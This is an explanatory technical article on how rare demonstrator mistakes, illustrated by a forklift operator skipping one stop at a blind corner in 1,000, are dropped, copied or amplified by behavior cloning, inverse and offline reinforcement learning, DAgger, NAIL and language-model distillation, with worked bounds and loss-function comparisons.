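# How rare demonstrator mistakes become learned behavior in imitation and apprenticeship learning

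## Demonstrators, learners and what it means to adopt a mistake

Imitation learning, or learning from demonstrations, is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from records of someone performing it. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than writing rules for it or defining a score for good performance. Driving is the classic example. In 1988, the ALVINN project at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts this among the field's earliest successes. Researchers have since applied imitation learning to helicopters, robot arms, game-playing programs and text generation.

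Demonstrators make mistakes, and the recorded demonstrations include them. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review of how researchers obtain and use expert examples, notes that flawless data are rare and that many projects treat flawed demonstrations as optimal. This practice matters most when a flaw is both dangerous and rare, because rare flaws are easy to overlook in a large dataset.

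### A forklift operator and a blind corner

Suppose a forklift operator works in a warehouse whose aisles meet at blind corners. The rule is to stop and look before each corner. The operator follows it at 999 corners out of 1,000 and drives through the other one without stopping.

A situation, which technical papers call a state, is everything relevant when the operator makes a decision, such as the truck's position and speed, its load, and the distance to the corner. An action is what the operator does in that situation, which at a corner means stopping or driving on. A demonstration, or trajectory, records each situation and action in one run of the task, in order from start to finish. The number of decisions in the run is its horizon, written H. If the truck passes 200 blind corners in a shift, and only the decisions at corners count, then H = 200.

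A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(action | situation). The operator drives on at a blind corner with probability 0.001, so π(drive on | blind corner) = 0.001. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so the learner has only the operator's recorded choices, which are samples from the policy.

A demonstrator can be a human or a machine. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) says the expert can be a person at a joystick, a scripted controller or a previously trained policy. An autopilot that misses one stop in 1,000 is as much a demonstrator as the human operator is.

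The mistake rate is the share of decisions in which the demonstrator takes the unsafe action, here 0.1%. The share of whole demonstrations that contain a mistake is much higher. If each skip is an independent accident, the chance that a shift of 200 corners contains at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The choice of unit also affects the possible remedies, since a shift with a skipped stop usually also contains 199 good ones. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), which presents a method for robot imitation, therefore targets "local mistake segments" inside demonstrations of mixed quality.

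### What each learner takes in and produces

Behavior cloning learns a policy from pairs of situations and demonstrated actions. It is ordinary supervised learning, like training a program to label photographs, except that the input is a situation and the label is the operator's action. Training adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the actions the operator took. The method needs no score or simulator, and nothing in its input marks one action as better than another, so training treats a skipped stop the same way as a stop. Santana states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally and the data therefore show the correct action.

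Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same records and produces a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. Planning, or trial and error in a simulator, then turns the reward into a policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares this method with cloning, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Cloning copies the turns an expert made and can fail at an intersection the expert never visited. An inferred reward might favor roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, a preference that applies on any street. The original definition, in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes, since it extracts the reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

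Apprenticeship learning means learning a task from demonstrations, often by inferring a reward and then planning with it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward. Recovering it is hard because many rewards fit the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

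Offline reinforcement learning uses a fuller record, in which each entry holds a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. Without any new driving, the learner tries to find the policy that collects the highest total reward, whether or not it resembles the operator's behavior. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, hand-written rules, expert demonstrations and earlier trained agents as possible sources of such data. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that the learner's estimates of future reward rest on extrapolation for actions that the data barely cover. A common remedy is to keep the policy near the data. The strictest form is a support constraint, which lets the learner use only actions that the dataset contains with more than negligible probability.

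Language models fit the same scheme. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and training on example texts amounts to behavior cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list text generation as an application of imitation learning, alongside robotics and driving.

### The demonstrator's mistakes and the learner's own

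In much of this literature, "mistake" means an error by the learner rather than the demonstrator. *DISEIL* (2026), a method for choosing which demonstrations to collect, opens with a typical account of this problem, known as compounding error. The learner copies a correct expert imperfectly, and its small mistakes take it into states it has never seen, where further mistakes accumulate.

The theory often sets the demonstrator's errors aside by construction. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π collects on average over the H decisions of a run. Foster and colleagues measure a learner's failure as its regret,

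J(demonstrator's policy) − J(learner's policy),

and they stress that the demonstrator's policy is arbitrary and "is not assumed to be optimal". This is a reasonable way to study imitation. It also means that a forklift policy which skips one stop in 1,000, exactly as the operator does, has a regret of zero. A theorem that keeps regret small guarantees performance close to the demonstrator's, and if the demonstrator is unsafe that guarantee is worth correspondingly less.

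Santana treats both kinds of error together. Human demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and make jerky movements, so "even perfect imitation" of them can degrade performance. The two kinds also look alike in the learner's behavior. A trained forklift may drive through a corner without stopping because the operator sometimes did, or because glare hid the corner from its camera. Training the same learner once on the original log and once on a copy with the skipped stops corrected would separate the causes. Any skipping that disappears in the second version came from the operator, and the rest is the learner's own error.

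Faulty records also cause problems. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that a dropped cup and a frozen camera can both yield an unsuccessful episode, though only the dropped cup carries useful information about behavior. If a speed sensor misses a stop that the operator made, the log will wrongly show that the operator skipped it.

### Dropping, copying and amplifying

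Let p be the operator's skip rate at blind corners and q the trained learner's. Three outcomes are possible:

- The learner drops the mistake: q is zero or close to it.
- The learner copies the mistake at the demonstrator's rate: q is about equal to p.
- The learner takes the unsafe action more often than the demonstrator did: q is larger than p.

A learner adopts a mistake if it takes the unsafe action at all. A learner with q = 0.0003 has therefore adopted the operator's mistake, though it makes it less often than the operator does. Saying only that a system "learned the mistake" omits the most important information, which is how often the system makes it. Suppose the warehouse installs the policy in 50 trucks that each pass 200 blind corners a day, for a total of 10,000 corners. The fleet would skip about ten stops a day at the operator's rate and about 100 at q = 0.01. Even copying the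 operator's rate exactly increases the total danger, because one operator's lapse now occurs in every truck.

Measuring q takes many trials. A learner that matches the operator's 0.1% skip rate has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-corner test without a skip. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 consecutive corners without a skip.

### Overall rate and local rate

The one-in-1,000 figure is an overall mistake rate, averaged over every corner in the log. A local mistake rate is the rate within one kind of situation, and it can be far higher. Suppose the log records 100 skips in 100,000 corners. The skips might be spread evenly, or all 100 might have happened at the corner by the loading dock in the last half hour of a shift, a situation that came up 125 times. In the second case, the local rate is 80% in that situation and zero everywhere else.

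The two rates are connected by a weighted average. If situations of kind k make up a share wₖ of all decisions and have local rate pₖ, then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

For the dock corner, 0.00125 × 0.8 = 0.001, which accounts for the entire overall rate. No single term can exceed the total, so pₖ is at most p divided by wₖ. This limit is tight for common situations. But if an operator's overall rate is 0.1%, the limit doesn't constrain pₖ for a situation that makes up less than 0.1% of the log, and the operator could skip the stop there every time.

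Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, design their method for demonstrators whose skills differ. They note that one demonstrator may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming, while standard algorithms treat all demonstrators alike and learn the weaknesses of each.

Local rates also complicate the comparison between p and q. Suppose dispatchers send the automated truck past the dock late in the shift four times as often as they sent the operator. Even if its local rates match the operator's exactly, its overall skip rate is 0.4%, four times the operator's. A tester has to compare the operator and the learner in the same situations to tell copying from amplification.

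### Slips and habits

A slip is a random lapse, so an operator who skips a stop by accident will almost certainly stop the next time the same situation arises. A habit is systematic, so the operator tends to skip the stop whenever that situation arises. Skips caused by slips are therefore rare in every situation, while a habit makes them frequent in at least one.

Researchers have modelled both. Beliaev and colleagues describe a demonstrator's choice among discrete actions as a mixture of the ideal policy, with weight ρ, and a uniformly random choice, with weight 1 − ρ. The weight can differ between situations. With two actions, and an ideal policy that always stops, the probability of a skip is (1 − ρ)/2, so the operator's 0.1% skip rate corresponds to ρ = 0.998. The skip rate can't exceed one half, even when ρ = 0, so the model can't represent the 80% habit at the loading dock.

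The errors in the flawed demonstrations used in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) are closer to habits. The demonstrations come from an early checkpoint, a snapshot of a policy saved partway through training, so the errors are those of a half-competent policy rather than random noise. But at least half of the demonstrations in those experiments are suboptimal, a much higher rate than one skipped stop in 1,000.

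Whether a learner can tell a habit from a slip depends on what the log records. If it records location and time of day, the dock habit has a local rate of 80%. Suppose the truck passed the dock corner 2,500 times over all hours. If the log recorded location but not time of day, the rate would be 100 skips in 2,500 passes, or 4%. If it recorded only "blind corner", the rate would be 0.1%, indistinguishable from a slip. Osa and colleagues describe a related case in which a person walks around an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss, and the robot learns to make the detour even when nothing is in the way.

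### Mistakes that leave a trace and mistakes that do not

Some mistakes are easy to detect, such as a dropped pallet, which stops work and appears in the log. But a skipped stop almost always ends well. If none of the operator's 100 skips led to a collision and each saved three seconds, a reward based on pallets moved per hour would be slightly higher for the skips than for the stops. It would be lower only if a sensor detected the missing stop and the warehouse attached a penalty to it. Gao and colleagues point out that rewards built from measurements don't protect conditions that nobody measures. A robot can compute its distance to an object from positions, but it needs other evidence to determine whether a cup is clean.

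Plain behavior cloning never uses outcomes, so the distinction doesn't affect its training. The distinction does matter for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from outcomes, and for anyone searching a log for mistakes to remove.

### The questions about this operator

The same skipped stop reaches each learner in a different form, and each form raises its own question.

| Learner | How the skipped stop appears in the data | Question |
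|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | One pair "blind corner, drive on" among 999 pairs "blind corner, stop" | Does the trained policy skip one stop in 1,000, or does its way of picking an action push the rate down to zero or up? |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A run in which the operator saved three seconds and gave up a look around the corner | Does the inferred reward leave the skip as noise, or does it value time above the stop? |
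| Offline reinforcement learning | An entry with the skip, its reward and the situation that followed | If the reward favors speed and the log shows no harm, is one skip in 1,000 enough to make skipping the preferred action? |
| Language model trained on examples | A line in a written record of the shift | Does the model repeat the skip only at blind corners, or does its behavior change elsewhere too? |

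After imitation, developers often train the cloned policy further with a reward. A 0.1% chance of skipping the stop may or may not be enough for skips to occur during this training and be reinforced. Other systems let the learner call the operator when it is unsure. This helps only if the learner is unsure at the corner where it might skip the stop, and if the operator stops there when called.

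## How many demonstrations it takes, and what the theorems guarantee

A learner can copy a mistake only if the mistake is in its data, and a rare one may not be. If the operator skips each stop with probability p, independently of every other corner, a log of N corners contains no skip with probability

(1 − p)^N.

If an operator's chance of skipping the stop at each corner is p = 0.001, a warehouse that records five shifts of 200 corners has a 37% chance of getting a log with no skips. Over 3,000 corners, the chance is 5%. The odds are the same in a test of a trained learner with that skip rate. For small p, the chance of a clean log over N corners, (1 − p)^N, is close to e^(−pN), which falls to 5% at about pN = 3. N clean corners therefore show with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N, but they don't show that it is zero. After 10,000 clean corners the limit is 0.03%, which still allows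 three skips a day in a fleet that passes 10,000 corners a day.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that the operator has one bad shift in 100 and skips 20 of that shift's 200 stops. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but 3,000 corners are only 15 shifts, and the chance that none of them is bad is 0.99¹⁵, or 86% rather than 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 shifts, or 60,000 corners. When mistakes cluster, the number of separate shifts or operators in the log matters more than the number of decisions.

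The number of mistakes in a log also varies by chance. With p = 0.001 and 1,000 independent corners, the log has no skips 37% of the time, one skip 37% of the time, two 18% of the time and three or more 8% of the time. A learner that reproduced the frequencies in its log would skip at 0%, 0.1%, 0.2% or more, depending on the log. Its average rate over all possible logs would be exactly p.

### Errors that grow with the length of a run

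The first theorems about imitation concern how fast compounding error can grow. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for plain supervised learning worsens with the square of the horizon H. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the demonstrator's, measured in the situations that the demonstrator gets into. If each decision has a cost between 0 and 1, then

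learner's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + H²ε.

Let the cost be 1 for a skipped stop and 0 otherwise. With H = 200 and ε = 0.001, the extra term is 40 skipped stops per shift. If the 200 decisions had no effect on one another, it would be 0.2.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the square with a short calculation. The learner first departs from the demonstrator at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it gets the remaining H − t + 1 decisions wrong. Multiplying the two and summing over all t gives, on average, about 19 wrong decisions out of 200 for the forklift, so the bound of 40 has the right order of magnitude for such a learner. A forklift that takes one corner too wide might behave this way if it ends up in a position that no operator recorded.

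As with regret, the demonstrator's own mistakes don't count against the learner, which at ε = 0 keeps the operator's 0.2 skips per shift.

### Asking for labels where the learner goes

The standard correction is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It works in rounds:

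1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's runs.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat.

In early rounds the demonstrator may take over some actions, because a poorly trained policy reaches many situations that a better one would never reach. At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that does best on validation. The inventors tested the method on steering in a racing game, demonstrated by a human, and on Super Mario Bros., demonstrated by a near-optimal planning program. It beat earlier approaches in both games.

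DAgger's guarantee replaces H²ε with uHε, plus a constant. ε is the learner's error in the situations it actually visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only linearly with H. With u = 1, the forklift's extra term drops from 40 skips to 0.2, ignoring the constant. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u is as large as H and the advantage disappears. The survey *Physical AI* points out that the bound also assumes the learner can achieve a low error in the situations it visits.

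Querying is also difficult in practice because, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, and human experts then struggle to give useful corrections.

An operator who skips one stop in 1,000 while driving may also wrongly answer "drive on" to one in 1,000 of DAgger's questions. DAgger treats those answers as correct, and its guarantee still compares the learner's performance with the operator's, including the skipped stops.

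### Situations the demonstrator never visited

Rajaraman and colleagues studied how well any learner can do with N recorded runs of a task that has a finite number of situations, |S|. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation at the same step, cloning copies that action exactly wherever the log covers the situation, so all of its error comes from situations missing from the log. The learner's expected shortfall in reward is then at most on the order of |S|H²/N. They also constructed tasks in which no learner can do better, even one that can query the demonstrator during the learner's own runs. This is consistent with DAgger's linear guarantee, because u is as large as H in the worst case.

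Rajaraman and colleagues also correct a common misreading of Ross and Bagnell's earlier result. The example of quadratic growth in that result concerns a learner that errs at a given rate ε, whatever the cause. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning makes no errors on the same example after a single demonstration.

For a demonstrator who acts partly at random, "Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning" analyzes a rule called MIMIC-EMP. In each situation that the log covers, the learner chooses actions with the frequencies observed from the demonstrator, and everywhere else it picks uniformly at random. Its expected shortfall is at most on the order of |S|H² log(N)/N, which is close to the best possible. On average, the learner skips stops as often as the operator does in covered situations, and skips half of them in the others, where it picks at random between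 two actions.

The second source doesn't depend on the operator's mistakes, and it can be much larger than the first. Suppose 10% of all corner passes are divided equally among 1,000 unusual kinds of corner, so that each kind makes up one pass in 10,000. A log of 10,000 independent passes has a 37% chance of missing any given kind. About 3.7% of the learner's passes will then be at corners of an unseen kind. If it guesses at random there, it will skip half of them, giving an overall skip rate of about 1.8%, 18 times the operator's. A neural network would generalize from similar corners instead of guessing, so its skip rate might be far lower.

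Knowing how actions change the situation, for example from an accurate simulator, reduces the error caused by situations missing from the demonstrations. With a consistent demonstrator, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this setting lowers the shortfall to the order of |S|H^(3/2)/N or H√(|S|/N), whichever is smaller. The algorithm still copies the demonstrator exactly in situations that appear in part of the recorded data, so the policy repeats any mistake recorded there.

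### Matching whole runs

Foster and colleagues removed much of the dependence on horizon by measuring closeness over entire runs instead of single decisions. The learner they study finds which policy π in a set Π of candidates makes the recorded runs most probable. It does this by minimizing the log loss, which is the sum of log(1/π(action | situation)) over all recorded decisions.

Let P be the demonstrator's probability distribution over complete runs and Q the learner's. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

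D² = sum over all runs of (√P(run) − √Q(run))².

It is 0 when the distributions agree and 2 when they have no run in common. If Π is finite and contains the demonstrator's own policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner trained on n independent runs satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where log is the natural logarithm and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The horizon doesn't appear. It can return through |Π|, since a learner that needs a separate rule for every step has far more candidates to choose from. That is why the bound fits with the H² of Rajaraman and colleagues, who allow a different rule at every step.

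For a consistent demonstrator, the result limits the shortfall in reward to 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the largest total reward in a run. For a demonstrator with random lapses, the bound generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions on Π, querying the demonstrator online can't improve on these rates, though it can help in particular cases. In one of their constructions, the demonstrator's first action is very hard to imitate, but its second is simple and corrects for any first action. An online learner can learn the second action without learning to imitate the first.

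Their experiments agree with the theory where its assumptions hold. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow significantly as they lengthened the runs. It did grow in a task of closing nested brackets, which they attribute to longer bracket strings requiring a more complex policy.

### A ceiling on one rare event

A small average shortfall can hide a rare disaster, so safety calls for a bound on a specific event. Let B be any set of runs, such as those in which the truck enters a crossing while someone is in it. P(B) is the share of the demonstrator's runs that fall in B, and Q(B) is the learner's share. Keep only the terms of D² that belong to runs in B. By the triangle inequality, these terms add up to at least (√Q(B) − √P(B))², and the remaining terms can't be negative. Hence

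√Q(B) ≤ √P(B) + D.

For example, with one million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000 runs, log(|Π|/δ) is 16.8, so D² is at most 0.00336 and D at most 0.058. If B happens in 0.1% of the demonstrator's runs, √P(B) is 0.0316. Then D + √P(B) is at most 0.0896, and its square is at most 0.0080. The learner may therefore do B in up to about 0.8% of its runs, eight times the demonstrator's rate.

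The definition of D² has to match the bound. Some papers put a factor of ½ in front of the sum, which halves both D² and its limit, and the inequality then needs √(2D²) in place of D. Combining the halved limit with the unhalved inequality gives 0.5% instead of 0.8%. Foster and colleagues print a related inequality, Q(B) ≤ 2P(B) + D², which would also give about 0.5%, but its constant is too small. Two distributions that differ only in the probability of B, with P(B) = 0.1% and Q(B) = 0.8%, have a D² of 0.0034 and violate it.

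Exchanging P and Q in the same argument gives the lower bound √Q(B) ≥ √P(B) − D whenever the right-hand side is positive. The table uses the same one million policies and δ = 0.05.

| Demonstrator's rate of B, per run | Learner's possible rate after 10,000 runs | Runs needed to hold the learner to twice the demonstrator's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.34% | no number is enough |
| 0.01% | 0 to 0.46% | about 2 million |
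| 0.1% | 0 to 0.8% | about 196,000 |
| 1% | 0.18% to 2.5% | about 19,600 |
| 18% | 14% to 23% | about 1,100 |

The last row gives the forklift operator's chance of skipping at least one stop in a shift of 200 corners. Because the theorem is stated in terms of runs, it gives a fairly tight guarantee for this common event and a loose one for a skip that coincides with a pedestrian. For a small rate p, the number of runs in the last column is about 196/p, while about 3/p runs are enough to be 95% sure of recording the event at least once. Guaranteeing that the learner won't double the rate of a rare mistake therefore takes about 65 times as many runs as seeing the mistake once.

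More data tightens both limits. At 196,000 runs, an event that occurs in 0.1% of the demonstrator's runs must occur in between 0.034% and 0.2% of the learner's. With this much data, the theorem guarantees that the learner adopts the mistake, as any accurate imitator must.

These figures are worst-case limits rather than forecasts, and they assume a small set of candidate policies. A neural network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. If every setting counts as a candidate policy, the bound on D² drops below 2, the largest value D² can take, only after 11 million runs. Sharper measures of a policy class's size exist, but the 0.8% figure is not a guarantee for a real network.

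The guarantee also requires the demonstrator's policy to be among the candidates. If the operator's skipping depends on the time of day and the log doesn't record the time, no candidate can match it. Foster and colleagues extend their guarantee to such mismatches, but how the mismatch is measured determines whether the guarantee again depends on the horizon.

Continuous actions are another difficulty. Unlike the choice between stopping and driving on, a steering angle can take any value, so a learner almost never reproduces the demonstrator's angle exactly. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, review results showing that log loss doesn't work here if the demonstrator is consistent. They divide the range of actions into bins and recover a guarantee if the system is stable and the policy is smooth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection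 Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that adding noise to the demonstrator's actions is another way around the problem. The guarantee then covers noisy runs, but a truck in service would drive without the noise.

### Learning what the demonstrator meant to do

So far the target has been the demonstrator's actual behavior. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, set a harder target, which is to match the demonstrator without the mistakes. In their model, a clean expert follows a policy π*, but the learner sees only a corrupted version,

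(1 − η) π* + η ν,

where η is the noise level and ν is the policy that produces the corrupted actions. At each decision the demonstrator follows ν with probability η. If ν sometimes picks the right action by chance, the visible mistake rate is below η.

With a fixed log of the noisy demonstrator's runs, the number of runs that the learner needs grows in proportion to

(1 − η)^−(H+2).

For the forklift, with η = 0.001 and H = 200, the factor is only 1.2. With H = 100, it is about 2.8 at η = 0.01 and about 187 at η = 0.05. The factor starts to matter when ηH is near 1, which means about one corrupted action per run.

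The share of uncorrupted runs, (1 − η)^H, explains this growth. It is 37% in the second case and 0.6% in the third. If one wrong action early in a task leads to a part of the building from which nobody can return, only uncorrupted runs show what to do late in a correct run. In a log with η = 0.05, those are six runs in 1,000. Sriraman and colleagues constructed a task with three actions in which this exponential growth is unavoidable for any learner that works from a fixed log, even if it is given the exact values of η and ν.

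It is a worst case. A skipped stop usually leaves the truck in the aisle it would have reached anyway, so the later corners of that shift are still good examples. The factor matters most where a mistake spoils everything after it, as a wrong intermediate result does in a calculation.

### Why asking on the learner's own runs helps

Suppose instead that the learner acts, and the same noisy demonstrator gives an action for every situation the learner reaches. The demonstrator's wrong answers go into the dataset, but nobody carries them out. A bad answer at corner 10 therefore doesn't affect where the truck is at corner 11, and each answer follows the clean expert with probability at least 1 − η, however long the run. In the theorem, this reduces the exponential factor to 1/(1 − η)², which lowers it from 187 to 1.1 at η = 0.05.

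Sriraman and colleagues call their algorithm for this setting NAIL. It starts with equal weights on all candidate policies. In each round it acts with the weighted mixture, collects the demonstrator's noisy answers, and raises the weight of the policies that make those answers most probable, given the known noise. DAgger collects labels in the same way, but its guarantee is relative to the demonstrator's actual behavior. NAIL can target the clean expert because it accounts for the noise.

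The result depends on several assumptions:

- The set of candidates is finite and contains the clean expert's policy.
- The learner knows η and ν.
- On the actions that the candidate policies would take, ν doesn't put far more probability than those policies do. This always holds if the policies are deterministic. Without it, the number of queries can grow with the horizon, though polynomially rather than exponentially.

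The second assumption is unrealistic, and Sriraman and colleagues drop it in a separate result for deterministic experts. That result requires α(1 + ρ) < 1, where α is an upper limit on the noise level and ρ is an upper limit on the probability that ν assigns to any single wrong action. Typing errors spread over a large keyboard easily satisfy this condition because ρ is small.

The forklift has only two actions, so if the noise always results in driving on, ρ is 1 and the condition becomes α < ½. An operator who accidentally skips one stop in 1,000 meets it by a wide margin, and repeated questions would identify stopping as the intended action. The habit at the loading dock, where the operator skips 80% of stops late in the shift, fails the condition. Asked repeatedly about that corner, the operator answers "drive on" four times out of five, and the learner can't tell from the answers that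 stopping is correct. Querying the operator on the learner's own runs therefore removes occasional slips but not a habit the operator follows most of the time.

### Experiments with imperfect teachers

In language models, this kind of querying is called on-policy distillation. A student model writes a text, and a teacher model supplies or scores the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position. The offline alternative is to train the student on texts the teacher wrote. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among recent systems that combine distillation with other training.

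Sriraman and colleagues first tested their theory on modular addition. A small network had to add 31 numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, and write down each running sum. The experimenters started with an almost perfect teacher and, at each step, replaced its answer with a random digit from 0 to 6 with probability 0.2. After the first wrong running sum, every later answer was random. One random digit in seven is correct by luck, so the probability that a run had no errors was (1 − 0.2 × 6/7)³¹, or about 0.3%. Roughly 9,000 of the three million recorded runs were fully usable.

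Behavior cloning learned nothing from those runs, even after more than a million of them, while two versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. When the teacher was uncorrupted, behavior cloning learned fastest.

Standard on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy teacher. It samples each token from the student's probabilities, whereas the NAIL versions always choose the student's most probable token. Random sampling produced wrong running sums, after which the teacher's answers were random too. In this task, therefore, it was not enough to query the teacher on the student's own runs, because the student also had to stay on paths where the teacher's answers were still informative.

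A 20% corruption rate is too high to count as rare, and the lowest nonzero rate Sriraman and colleagues tried was 5%. At 0.1%, about 97% of the 31-step runs would contain no mistakes, so a fixed log would include plenty of good examples. In some intermediate settings, a little noise even sped up cloning, probably because the flawed runs exposed the learner to situations that perfect runs never reach.

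Their second test used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters. The student had 270 million parameters and solved 9.09% of the problems before training. To make the teacher noisy, the experimenters raised its sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which made it choose less probable tokens more often and cut its accuracy from 59.89% to 0%.

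| Training method | Modular addition, 20% noise | GSM-8K, ordinary teacher | GSM-8K, noisy teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning on the teacher's runs | learned nothing | well below all online methods | 0% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | learned nothing | up to about 40% | 0% |
| NAIL versions | 100% | up to about 40% | above 9.09% |

According to the paper's main text, only one version of NAIL succeeded with the noisy GSM-8K teacher, but according to its appendix, both did. The version named in both places uses the teacher's probabilities to score the student's tokens. A higher temperature flattens these probabilities without changing their order, so a teacher that writes gibberish can still rank good tokens above bad ones. Such a teacher has little in common with a careful operator who lapses once in 1,000 corners, so the result is better evidence about learning from heavy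 noise than about rare unsafe acts.

Later experiments complicate the case for querying. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) independently varied the loss and whether the teacher or student wrote the training text, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Both losses were forms of KL divergence, which measures how far one model's token probabilities are from another's. Forward KL, which averages over the teacher's choices, worked about equally well on either model's text. Reverse KL, which averages over the student's choices, worked better on the student's own text. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that continually resampling text from the student helped only when student and teacher already overlapped strongly. For poorly matched pairs, text sampled once from the student before training worked better.

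A failed run can still contain useful guidance. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), students learned effectively from a teacher that had received further training, even when that teacher solved none of the training problems. Problems that both teachers in the comparison got wrong produced slightly larger gains than problems both got right. The correctness of a teacher's final answer is thus a poor guide to what a student learns from its individual steps. A successful run may also teach a bad step, which is a safety concern.

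*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) presents a method that gives more weight to individual teacher actions that raise the student's expected final reward and less to those that don't. The method improved results in mathematics, coding and medical questions. It can still reinforce mistakes if the reward is poorly chosen. For example, a reward for pallets moved per hour would favor the skipped stop.

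## How the training loss and the choice of action treat a rare mistake

The training loss and the rule for choosing actions largely determine what the trained policy does with a skipped stop in the log. The training loss is the formula that scores how far the policy's output is from the recorded action. The rule turns that output into an action while the truck is driving. Depending on how the two are combined, a mistake made 0.1% of the time can stay at that rate or disappear, and a mistake made 60% of the time can come to happen every time.

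### What each loss learns

Let p be the operator's mistake rate in one situation that appears many times in the log. Assume that the network can fit any value and that training finds the best fit.

When the policy chooses from a short list of actions, behavior cloning normally uses log loss, as Santana explains. If the policy skips with probability q, its average loss in this situation is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

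which is smallest at q = p. One might expect 999 stops to drown out a single skip. They don't, because each correction is proportional to the policy's error on that example. A recorded skip raises the log-odds of skipping, log(q/(1 − q)), in proportion to 1 − q, and a recorded stop lowers them in proportion to q. At q = 0.001, one skip pushes up by 0.999, and 999 stops together push down by 999 × 0.001, which is also 0.999. Log loss therefore reproduces the demonstrator's rate, which is why Foster and colleagues' guarantee covers the demonstrator's mistakes too.

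When p is small, a moderate difference between q and p raises the loss only slightly. With p = 0.001, the average loss per decision is 0.0003 nats higher than at q = p if the policy skips twice as often as the operator, and 0.0014 nats higher if it skips a tenth as often. A real network can easily end up at either rate. Training does not push it to q = 0, because a single recorded skip makes the loss infinite there.

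Classification loss counts how often the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator skips 0.1% of stops, a policy that always stops is wrong in 0.1% of cases, while one that randomly skips 0.1% of stops is wrong in about 0.2%. The best policy under this loss therefore always takes the demonstrator's most common action in each situation. Engineers rarely train on this count directly because a small change in the network's weights usually leaves it unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. They get the same behavior by training with log loss and then always picking the most likely action.

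Osa and colleagues report that squared error is the most common loss for continuous actions such as steering angles, and show that minimizing it amounts to fitting a bell curve around the policy's output. The output that minimizes it is the average of the demonstrated actions. If the operator steers straight in 99% of frames and makes a 30-degree wrong turn in the other 1%, the policy never makes the full wrong turn but steers 0.3 degrees off in every frame.

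A policy trained with absolute error instead learns the median, which stays at zero degrees as long as wrong turns make up less than half of the frames. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a robot policy that learns several quantiles of the demonstrated actions during training but acts only on the median.

| Loss | What the policy learns | 30-degree wrong turn in 1% of frames | The same turn in 60% of frames |
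|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | The demonstrated frequencies | 30 degrees with probability 1% | 30 degrees with probability 60% |
| Classification loss | The most common action | 0 degrees | 30 degrees |
| Squared error | The average | 0.3 degrees | 18 degrees |
| Absolute error | The median | 0 degrees | 30 degrees |

### Good actions that average into a bad one

Squared error can also create a mistake that no demonstrator made. Suppose a pallet blocks the middle of an aisle, and operators steer 20 degrees left around it half the time and 20 degrees right the other half. The average is straight ahead, into the pallet. *ABC* (2022) shows this effect in a toy problem with demonstrated actions clustered around −1 and +1. Behavior cloning produced −0.07, while a method designed to settle on one cluster succeeded. In a navigation task with two possible targets, cloning earned no meaningful reward.

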